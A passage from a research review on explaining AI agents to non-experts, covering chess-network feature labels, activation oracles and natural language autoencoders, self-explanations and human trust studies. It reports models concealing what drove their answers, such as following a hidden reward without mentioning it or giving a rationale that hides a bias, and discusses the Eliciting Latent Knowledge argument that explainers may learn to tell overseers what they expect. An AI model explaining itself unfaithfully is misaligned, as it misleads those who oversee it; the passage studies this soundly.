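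The main comparison is between NeuronScope and the same system without the rewriting step, so the gain doesn't show that separating meanings makes labels more accurate. NeuronScope may also count too many meanings, because it groups descriptions by their wording. For a neuron that responds to the names of American university towns, it gave three labels: the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for an institution or event, and any populated place in the world. Rolla fits both of the other labels, so the three look more like one idea at different levels of breadth than separate meanings.

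### Labels for chess and Go networks

Board games should be a good place to test labels, because a program can check whether "a piece is pinned" is true of a position. *Evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models* matches features from chess and Othello models to about 1,000 board properties that code can compute, without using a language model. Researchers who study game-playing networks have mostly labelled features in this way or by hand. For instance, *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* examines how the network Leela Zero processes ladders, which are long chases where one player keeps threatening to capture.

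In *Interpretability of SAE features representing check*, Kutasov and Steinberg looked more closely at 30 features that had seemed to detect check perfectly in ChessGPT, a small language model that reads games as text. Many responded only to some kinds of check. When a reader suggested having Anthropic's Claude write the labels, one of the two researchers predicted the same problem as in the bishop example, since check is so rare that the label "is in check" would separate a feature's active positions from random ones almost perfectly.

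Lin and colleagues assessed features of the Leela network BT4 using human ratings and hand-written rules. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to one kind of pattern. The features that replaced BT4's ordinary neurons averaged 4.15 out of 5, compared with 2.05 for the neurons. The rules gave more exact results. A feature labelled as detecting an enemy knight was active on every enemy knight and nothing else. Another was labelled as detecting a checkmate threat by the enemy queen. That threat was present in 67 percent of the cases where the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 10 percent of the cases where the threat was present. A beginner told that this feature detects checkmate threats would expect it to respond far more often than it does.

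### Do correct parts add up to a correct account?

Suppose that better methods eventually fix all of these labels. The case for building explanations of decisions from them would be:

1. Each feature that affects the choice has a label that correctly describes when it is active.
2. The network's choice depends only on those features.
3. So the labels of the active features describe everything that went into the choice.
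4. So a list of those labels correctly explains the choice.

The step from 3 to 4 fails because a list of features doesn't show how the network combines them. Two chess engines could both have the features "enemy king exposed" and "own king exposed". The first might attack whenever the enemy king is exposed, and the second only if its own king is also safe. When both kings are exposed, the same two labels apply to both engines, but the first attacks and the second defends because they combine the features differently. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a related philosophical point, that concepts are not propositions. "King", "exposed" and "attack" can be parts of many different claims.

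Something close to this happens in Maia-2, a chess network that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examines positions where the network predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts were about 96 percent accurate at every rating, so the network represented the same threats whether it was imitating a novice or an expert. Yet at the lowest ratings it chose the best move only 14.4 percent of the time. Retraining only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, raised this to 82.8 percent.

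The network therefore had the information it needed for the better move but was using it differently. The same final layer normally serves every rating, so the activations must also differ in some way that the 172 concepts don't capture. An explainer that listed the concepts would give the same explanation for the blunder and the best move.

Circuit tracing answers the objection by adding the connections between features to the account. For a given move, Lin and colleagues suppress each active feature and keep those that change the move's probability most. They then suppress each of these in turn and measure the effect on later features:

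strength of connection = (later feature's activity after suppression − activity before) / activity before

If suppressing a feature for the bishop's support lowers a later checkmate feature from 5 to 2, the connection has a strength of −0.6. In the invented example, this method can tell the two engines apart when both kings are exposed, because suppressing "own king exposed" makes the second engine more likely to attack but doesn't affect the first.

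The reply works only as far as the features have usable labels. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tried to match the features of a small Othello network to rules about the board. Rules described 58.1 percent of features almost perfectly in the first layer but only 1.8 percent in the last, where the network is closest to choosing a move. Zhang concludes that tracing a complete circuit through this network is still an unsolved problem. The network was trained on random games, so it learned the rules of Othello but no strategy. The features of a network trained to win may be even harder to describe.

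Suppressing one feature at a time can also miss backups. If either of two features is enough to produce a move, removing just one changes nothing, and a trace would leave out both. ChessGPT seems to have some kind of backup. Kutasov and Steinberg found that strengthening its check features made king moves more likely, so the network uses them. But when they deleted the plus sign that marks a check in the game record, the 30 features almost stopped activating, and the network still produced legal moves about 60 percent of the time. That is more than they would expect if the network had lost the information about the check. They did the project in five days and warn that it may contain errors.

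A trace also covers only one of the many positions a strategy applies to. The two invented engines produce the same trace when the enemy king is exposed and the engine's own king is safe, and "it attacked because the enemy king was exposed" is a faithful explanation for both. A beginner who takes that sentence as the second engine's strategy will wrongly expect it to attack when both kings are exposed. To explain the strategy, someone has to trace that position too and add the exception "unless its own king is in danger".

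## Models that put another model's activations into words

Unlike a feature label, which describes one part of a network across many inputs, a verbaliser describes in words whatever a network's activations contain at a single moment. LLAMIA and QUEEN do something like this with a chess network, but in most of the research one language model reads the activations of another, and the model being read is the observed agent.

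Reading activations takes substantial resources, so it is worthwhile only if it yields privileged information. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, use the term for anything that inspecting a model's internals reveals but questioning the model doesn't. If a verbaliser reads Leela's activations and writes that Black's king is exposed, the listener could have seen that on the board. But Sandmann and colleagues observed that, in some puzzles, an early layer found a checkmate and the later layers rejected it. A verbaliser that reported this would give the listener information that neither the board nor Leela's move could show.

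### Three ways to turn activations into text

The simplest method, Patchscopes, needs no training if a model reads its own activations. It copies the activation for one word of a text and inserts it into a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is". If the text was about the Eiffel Tower and the activation encodes the tower's location, the model may continue with "Paris". Jenner and colleagues similarly copied activations to see whether Leela's move changed, but Patchscopes is meant to produce a readable answer.

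An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. In the version by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the oracle's prompt contains some placeholders and a question, such as whether a text is positive. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation from the observed model:

new activation = placeholder's activation + size of placeholder's activation × (copied activation / size of copied activation)

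The scaling keeps a copied activation with very large values from overwhelming the rest of the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. In each example, the oracle had to answer a question about instructions the observed model had received, answer a yes-or-no question about a text, or give the words just before or after the activations.

Few questions about a model's thinking have known answers. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, released in May 2026, avoid the need for them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the observed model together. The verbaliser turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the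 average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

loss = average of ‖original activation − rebuilt activation‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / loss from always guessing the average activation

If always guessing the average gives a loss of 10 and rebuilding from the text gives a loss of 3, the fraction is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

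Both copies first learn from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This training brings the fraction to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for text that helps the reconstructor, and raises the fraction to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Researchers don't ask the verbaliser a question, so its input contains no hint about what they expect to find. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. An oracle asked whether the model had identified the user as Russian could have answered yes based on the question alone. The verbaliser's output mentioned Russian without such a question, well before the reply began. The researchers later found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

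### When the input text is enough

Millicent Li and colleagues checked whether passing a common test of verbalisers requires any privileged information. In this test, the observed model reads a text that mentions, for example, the United States, and the verbaliser must name the country's currency from that model's activations. Other questions ask for an athlete's sport or a star's constellation. For comparison, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the same model the text and the question, without activations. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of question.

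| What answered the question | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Trained question-answerer with activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes with activations | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The trained question-answerer is a forerunner of activation oracles. It must have used the activations, since it had no other way to identify the country mentioned in the text. But once it had identified the country, it could answer "the dollar" from facts it had already learned. The test therefore can't show whether a verbaliser conveys anything beyond the input.

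The researchers also trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from Llama's activations. An ordinary copy of Llama answering from the rebuilt text again averaged 0.64. A verbaliser could therefore succeed by reconstructing the observed model's input and answering from that text, a shortcut known as text inversion.

Models mostly failed to read activations from a different model family. When Ministral read Llama's activations, the trained method scored between 0 and 0.20 on the six kinds of question, compared with 0.41 to 0.84 when Llama read its own. This is a problem for chess and Go because an engine doesn't produce language, so a copy of it can't serve as the verbaliser. QUEEN needed a stage of training on board questions before its language model could make much use of Leela's activations.

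### Facts that only one model knows

Millicent Li and colleagues then designed a test that a verbaliser couldn't pass using general knowledge. They invented people and gave each one a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, kind of music, sport and board game. They trained the observed model, but not the verbaliser, on biographies of these people and interviews with them. The verbaliser would therefore get these facts right only if it reported what the observed model knew.

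There were three versions. In the first, the facts were typical for someone with that name. In the second, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, so that a name no longer helped in guessing them. In the third, both the names and the facts were made up. The table gives the average accuracy over the six facts, with Llama in both roles.

| Facts the observed model had learned | Input text only | Trained question-answerer | Patchscopes |
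|---|---|---|---|
| Typical for the name | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The researchers confirmed that the observed model had learned the fantasy facts, yet neither verbaliser reported any of them. Patchscopes' score on the shuffled facts came mostly from sports and board games, where there are few common answers to guess from and it gets many attempts at each question. The verbalisers' answers about the shuffled people were closer to the typical facts than to the facts the observed model had learned. They seem to have guessed from the names, as an explainer might guess a chess engine's reasons from chess books.

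Next, the researchers trained the verbaliser on fantasy people as well. Accuracy rose to 0.24 for the trained question-answerer and 0.35 for Patchscopes. They then applied this verbaliser to an ordinary Llama that had never been trained on the fantasy people, so a faithful verbaliser would have had nothing to report. Accuracy was 0.27 and 0.37, slightly higher than when the observed model had been trained on the facts. Lucky guesses probably account for part of these scores, since each fact had at most ten possible values, but the observed model can't have supplied the answers.

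A similar test would work in chess. Two of McGrath and colleagues' four AlphaZero networks favoured a knight move in the Ruy Lopez and the other two did not, so a verbaliser that reports what a network computes should describe the two pairs differently. A verbaliser that infers the position and relies on general chess knowledge would describe all four the same way.

### Where activations add something

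Verbalisers can sometimes recover information that isn't in the input text. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles recovered facts and tendencies that an observed model had learned in training, even though the oracles had never trained on activations from such a model. Training the oracles on more varied data generally helped. Some of the difference from Millicent Li and colleagues' results may therefore come from how the verbaliser was trained.

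Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared a verbaliser's descriptions with the input itself. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to guess a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language, using either the text or the verbaliser's descriptions of Qwen's activations while reading it. Across 32 phrasings of each question, Qwen was almost always more accurate with the descriptions. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen when it read only the text. So how much a verbaliser adds depends on how well the listener can read the input. A description of Leela's activations might tell a beginner what a master would see on the board.

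These results concern what a model has detected, but an explanation must also identify what affected its choice. *Would this change your answer?* tests this. In one case, the language model Gemma misdescribed a short random-number program in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the program's "max" and "min" as "a" and "b". They collected many such cases and asked another language model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with an activation oracle, an autoencoder's descriptions or labelled features than with the conversation alone.

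The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the descriptions stated a cause only 0.6 percent of the time. A list of feature labels also doesn't connect the prompt to the behaviour.

### False details and true themes

Anthropic's autoencoders confabulate at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another Claude model extract claims from the descriptions and compare them with the text the observed model had read. Claims about broad themes were true more often than claims about specific details. Most false claims were at least related to the text. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

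A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in descriptions of neighbouring words. Another possible check is to delete a claim and see whether reconstruction gets worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

These checks cover only claims about the input, which a listener can verify by reading that input. The claims about the model's reasoning are the ones that could convey privileged information, and there is no text to check them against. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an account for general readers, recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming findings with other methods.

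Non-experts can't sort true details from false ones, so a description that kept only the themes would suit them. But they would learn nothing about the model from a theme such as "this is about Korean history." Shortening descriptions to two or three sentences also made the reconstructor substantially worse at rebuilding the activations, so a short version loses much of the information in the full one.

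Some themes in the descriptions do explain a model's behavior. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate trace of the model's features supported this account.

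*Would this change your answer?* points out that Opus could guess this cause, and those in three other published cases, from a description of the behaviour alone. The explanation of the tool case may well be correct, but the case doesn't show that anyone needed the activations to find it.

### Editing the rhyme

Editing a description can test whether it matches something the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the second. The researchers then took these steps:

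1. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description.
2. They had the reconstructor turn the original and edited descriptions into two activations.
3. They subtracted the original version from the edited one and added the difference, at a chosen strength, to the model's activation at the end of the first line.

When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled. The plan may also be spread over other words or layers, in which case a change at one point wouldn't affect all of it.

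Adding "mouse" to an activation might make the model write "mouse" whether or not it had a plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while a formula in its instructions rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty. This produced odd answers more often than a random change to the activation did, even though the edit didn't add any number for the model to repeat. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

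Both edits support only one theme in a description. The description that correctly mentioned a rabbit also included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the couplet.

### Why good reconstruction doesn't make the text true

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description need not be accurate for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation from it, because the text only needs enough information to identify the activation. Similarly, a shelf number leads a librarian to the right book without describing its plot.

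Suppose a verbaliser for a chess network writes "the bishop is in danger" whenever the activations encode a knight in danger. The reconstructor trains on these descriptions, so it learns to turn "bishop" into the activation for a knight. The reconstruction can be perfect even though these descriptions are all false.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the wording and order carried little hidden information. But these tests wouldn't catch the false bishop, because it would remain in the French translation. The initial training on Claude's summaries makes such a private vocabulary less likely, because both models begin with ordinary meanings. In some early runs without this training, the text became garbled while reconstruction kept improving.

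A verbaliser can also score well by repeating the input, without describing the model's thinking. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of Qwen's input and no description. It explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for one of their autoencoders.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. The method's descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. But simple probes classified the same activations better than the model that wrote the descriptions, and Chalnev didn't take the 95.7 percent figure as evidence that the descriptions were good.

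Training for reconstruction can even make descriptions less useful. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, scores on all the evaluations improved at first. With further training, reconstruction continued to improve, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or how the model had solved a mathematics problem. Rewarding true claims helped only when the reward was limited to a short final phase. When it was applied throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For example, it described one text as an "academic event or presentation announcement". The reward also did not cover claims about the model's inner state, because the judge could not check them.

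*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes judging each claim separately by whether it is true of the activation. This would catch the false claim about the bishop, but it wouldn't show that the network used the information. To show that, someone has to change the activation and see whether the network's choice changes, as in the rhyme test.

### Better oracles and their blind spots

Activation oracles confabulate too. In March 2026, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda reported in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* that an oracle made up answers when asked what number a model was about to give for an arithmetic problem. The oracle was also barely better than chance at telling whether a model was about to answer A or B.

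In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make text inversion a less useful shortcut. They split a model's written reasoning in two, gave the oracle activations from the first part, and asked about the second. They wrote the questions so that the text of the first part would help little. They also used activations from several layers, trained on the observed model's own writing, and added the activations more strongly. Together, these changes raised their benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Stronger activations alone raised the score for avoiding invented details from 79 to 85 percent.

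Some earlier failures came from how researchers had scored the answers. On one task, an oracle nearly always answered "no" and so was right half the time, no better than guessing. But it gave "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct than when it wasn't, and a measure based on those probabilities scored it 0.83, where 0.5 is chance.

Asking the same question several times is another way to catch confabulations. In a test with a hidden word, the oracle's single answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3 percent were right, but about four out of five cases went unanswered. For a non-expert, an oracle that often gives no answer may be better than one that always answers fluently.

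Repetition doesn't help when an oracle consistently leaves something out. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on models that each hid a particular word. In the clearest comparison, an oracle named the word hidden by the model it was trained on only 35 percent of the time. An oracle trained on the original model named the same word 94 percent of the time, and oracles trained on models hiding other words named it 71 percent of the time. The missing word was still detectable in the first oracle's own activations, so that oracle had received the information but didn't report it.

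A likely reason is that the word was present throughout training and was rarely the answer to a question, so the oracle learned to treat it as background. If the same thing happened with a chess engine that weighs king safety in every position, an oracle trained on that engine might stop mentioning king safety. A listener would wrongly conclude that king safety didn't affect the engine's moves.

### Does a model explain itself better than an outsider?

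A language model can also describe its own decisions, and it might have an advantage over an outside explainer because the same network produces both the decision and the explanation. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first's behaviour from the same records. If the first model predicts better, it must be drawing on something the records don't contain. They concluded that models can learn about themselves by introspection, though they found no such advantage in predicting whether a hint had influenced an answer.

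Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, extended the test from a model's behaviour to its internals. They trained several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, predict what would happen if someone replaced one of its activations, and predict whether removing part of the input would change its answer. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B generally did best, even against more capable models. When describing whole activations, for example, the copy scored 49.7 out of 100, while a Llama model almost nine times larger scored 12.6.

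But closely related models did about as well as the copy. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, scored 49.3. The larger Llama's score rose from 12.6 to 33.8 when the researchers first trained it to convert the smaller model's activations into its own format. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from compatible activations, and training can give a different model some of that compatibility. An explainer for Leela would start with none.

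Mayne and colleagues repeated their prediction test after replacing each model's written explanation of its answer with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations produced a normalised gain of 30 to 36 percent, which was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more than the outside explanations produced. This advantage was small but consistent, and it held even when the outside model was stronger. The outside explanations gave 88 to 95 percent of the same benefit, so most of the benefit came from a sensible account of why any model might give that answer.

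*Would this change your answer?* trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and trained each on the same data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The models were small and the task was different, so this doesn't contradict Mayne and colleagues, but it suggests that not every model can use self-knowledge whenever someone asks for an explanation.

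Self-explanations can still be useful without any special access. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that they helped both people and models predict answers to follow-up questions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text to change their own decision about it. Larger models succeeded more often. One prompting method produced edits that were closer to the reasons people give but less likely to change the decision, so the explanations became more convincing but less faithful.

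Self-explanations also leave out real causes. Opus 4.6 never mentioned the reward that was leading it to give even numbers. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who believed the explanation would have expected the car to go straight again, and nothing in the explanation suggested that the pedestrians' sex had affected the choice.

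## What non-experts take away, and what their approval rewards

Someone who reads GPT-5.2's explanation of the car dilemma may feel that they now understand the model, but they would still predict its next choice wrongly and could not tell from the text that they were mistaken. An explanation can provide a feeling of understanding, better predictions or the ability to notice a wrong explanation without providing the other two. People may approve of an explanation just for the feeling, so developers who train an explainer on listeners' approval may reward explanations that provide nothing else.

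### Describing an agent without predicting it

Anderson and colleagues asked non-experts to describe an agent and predict its actions. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. Most participants had played strategy games. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects each turn. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies were damaged.

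Participants predicted which target the agent would attack, then saw which one it attacked. One group saw only this, a second also saw saliency maps, a third also saw reward bars (the agent's separate estimates for each type of reward), and a fourth saw both. After 14 decisions, everyone described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions against their own knowledge of the agent.

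The group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. People who saw reward bars also did significantly better than people who didn't. The benefit of saliency maps was less certain (p = 0.09).

No group's predictions improved over the session. On three of the decisions, people with both explanations were the least accurate and people with neither were the most accurate. In one of these, a participant with no explanation correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to account for the agent's own health, which objects were friendly and the enemies' health, and chose the wrong target. People with both explanations also ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for all the other groups combined.

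Reward bars helped a few people notice a flaw in the agent. During training, its random attacks had sometimes hit its allies. Its reward estimates still included penalties for such accidents, even when it was attacking an enemy and no longer made random moves. Only eight participants pointed this out. All eight had seen the reward bars, but most people who saw the bars missed the flaw.

### Believing an answer because it comes with reasons

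Text is easier to read than bars and maps, which may make it easier to believe. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on high school graduates. The participants judged whether the language model DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered science and mathematics problems from India's engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

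Five groups of 25 saw different kinds of explanation. A second model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments in the last two rows of the table. The figures for wrong answers follow from the other two columns, because half of the answers were correct.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
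| R1's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. The full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 2, so it improved people's judgments overall as much as the two-sided arguments did. The conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, because it raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers. Two-sided arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 6 points, but that difference could easily be chance, because each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers.

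The benefit also depended on the listener. Reasoning and summaries helped most when participants were familiar with the problem, while two-sided arguments helped most when participants doubted they could solve it. A beginner reading about an engine's move usually has that doubt.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found a clearer effect on reliance. People were more likely to give the same answer as a language model when it included an explanation, whether the model was right or wrong. When the model was wrong, only 17.2 percent of those who read an explanation without sources answered correctly. Explanations also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. The drop in follow-up questions is a particular problem for chess commentary, because asking "Would it still have pushed the pawn if the king had been on f1?" is one of the few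 ways a beginner could catch a false reason.

People can also follow every sentence of an explanation without seeing which ones matter. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked people which steps in a model's written reasoning had influenced later steps, and compared their answers with the influence measured by changing the text. Participants were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Even on questions where most participants agreed, the majority's answer was right only 42 percent of the time.

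Unfaithful explanations are even harder to notice without something to compare them with. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one response at a time rated unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as genuine ones. People who read game commentary also normally see only one explanation.

### Grandmasters who learned without words

Researchers can also teach an agent's ideas without describing them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) did this with four of the world's best chess players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

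To find a concept, the researchers compared the line that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a direction in the network's activations that separated them. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and if activations from AlphaZero's own games represented it better than activations from human games did.

Each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept.

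A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well the players predicted the agent.

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' overall score rose from 25 to 47 percent. The improvement is probably real, but there was no comparison group that studied something else. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and that the players may have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general.

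Even at this level, players who felt they understood an idea could not always use it. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the earlier version of the study, describes a player who found AlphaZero's first move, studied the rest of its plan and commented, "Seems convincing to me." In a later puzzle on the same concept, the player considered AlphaZero's pawn move and rejected it. The scores may also understate what players had learned, because in the final round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another.

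This method relies on knowledge that novices don't have. After seeing one of AlphaZero's queen moves, a grandmaster wrote that it stopped a knight move, protected a pawn and prepared a later pawn advance. The grandmaster supplied the explanation that the researchers left out. A beginner looking at the same position would see only that the queen had moved, and four such examples would probably teach them very little.

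Novices therefore need words or much simpler examples. Cui and colleagues' students, many of them weak players, chose more of the engine's moves after reading text, although their puzzles were far easier. But putting AlphaZero's concepts into words may distort them. Schut and colleagues left out descriptions partly to avoid errors in generated text, and say that the concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying. A teacher could combine the two methods by giving a beginner a short description and then asking for predictions of the engine's move in new positions, so that the beginner would at least find out if the description led to wrong predictions.

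### When some of the advisers are lying

Beginners may also have to choose between conflicting explanations. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a game that tested whether a weaker player could benefit from stronger advisers when some were dishonest. The player, Alex, was rated very roughly 800 to 900 and played against a chess program that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. Three advisers, rated roughly 1500 to 1600, discussed each move with Alex in a group chat. One wanted Alex to win and two wanted Alex to lose, but Alex didn't know which was which.

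Alex won, but at the end thought there was a 70 percent chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had given mostly good advice to build trust, planning to sabotage the game later, but never got a real chance. Alex had focused on judging the suggested moves rather than identifying the liars, and found this easier than coming up with good moves alone.

One exchange shows that a reason can be a poor guide to whether an adviser is honest. Zane, the honest adviser, recommended moving the queen to d5. The liar also thought this was the best move, so he made up a warning that the queen might get trapped there, and Alex chose a different square. When the players checked the game with an engine afterwards, they found that the queen really could have been trapped on d5 and that Zane's advice had been bad.

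In a second game, a player who was new to chess had three advisers rated about 1900, two of them dishonest. The honest adviser warned against the decisive capture, but the player was short of time, made it anyway and lost his queen and then the game. He was sure that one adviser was lying and, once he learned there were two liars, correctly named the other. The player in the first game, by contrast, trusted a liar and won.

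The wider skill gap also meant that the advisers could rarely explain specific lines of play to the beginner, so they argued about general ideas, and the honest adviser found it harder to justify his suggestions. Zane organised only these two games, and the two differed in players, opponents and skill gaps. They show that such outcomes can happen, but not how often.

### Why approval may reward the wrong explainer

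If listeners often can't tell a faithful explanation from a plausible one, training an explainer to win their approval may not make it faithful. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) make the best-known version of this argument in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which they wrote at the Alignment Research Center, an organisation that works on making AI systems do what people intend.

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. One sequence would let a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake. To predict the video correctly, the system must somehow represent the theft, but a person watching the video would think the diamond was safe. The developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what the system has worked out.

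Applied to an explainer, the argument runs as follows:

1. People can reliably grade an explainer only on questions they can answer themselves.
2. On those questions, an explainer that reports what the agent computed and one that works out what a person would believe give the same answers.
3. Training on people's grades depends only on the answers, so it may produce either explainer.
4. Where graders make predictable mistakes, the explainer that works out their beliefs gets better grades.
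5. Where people can't tell what is happening, the two explainers may give different answers.
6. So training on human judgement can produce an explainer that says what the listener would believe, even when the agent computed something else.

Christiano and colleagues call the explainer that reports the agent's computation a "direct translator" and the other a "human simulator".

We can illustrate the fourth premise with the invented engine that moved its queen to h5 because it had miscounted the defenders of f7. Suppose club players grade explanations of 1,000 of that engine's moves. For 970 moves, they recognise the true reason and approve of it. For the other 30, the engine made a strange mistake, so they reject the true reason and approve of one that a good player might have had. A direct translator gets 970 approvals and a human simulator gets all 1,000. Random grading errors would not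 give the simulator this advantage, since neither explainer could predict them.

LLAMIA was partly trained this way, with GPT-4o's ratings in place of people's. The problem is worse for explanations of strategy than in the diamond example, because people can often check whether a diamond is in a room but rarely know why an engine made a move. Even in easy cases, they would grade an explanation largely on how plausible it sounds.

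### Objections to the argument

The argument shows only that training could produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method if they can describe any consistent way for it to fail. They accept that the agent has already worked out what is happening, and that reporting this may be the most natural way for a trained system to answer.

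How natural it is for an explainer to report what the agent computed depends on the agent. An explainer for Stockfish 8 could act as a "direct translator" and look up the handwritten king-safety score, which is much simpler than imitating a club player's beliefs. An explainer for Leela might have to combine thousands of unlabelled activations to do the same, so it could be easier to act as a "human simulator" and predict what a club player would say. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about penalties for complexity, which favour the direct translator when the agent's concepts are close to ours but may favour the human simulator when they are not.

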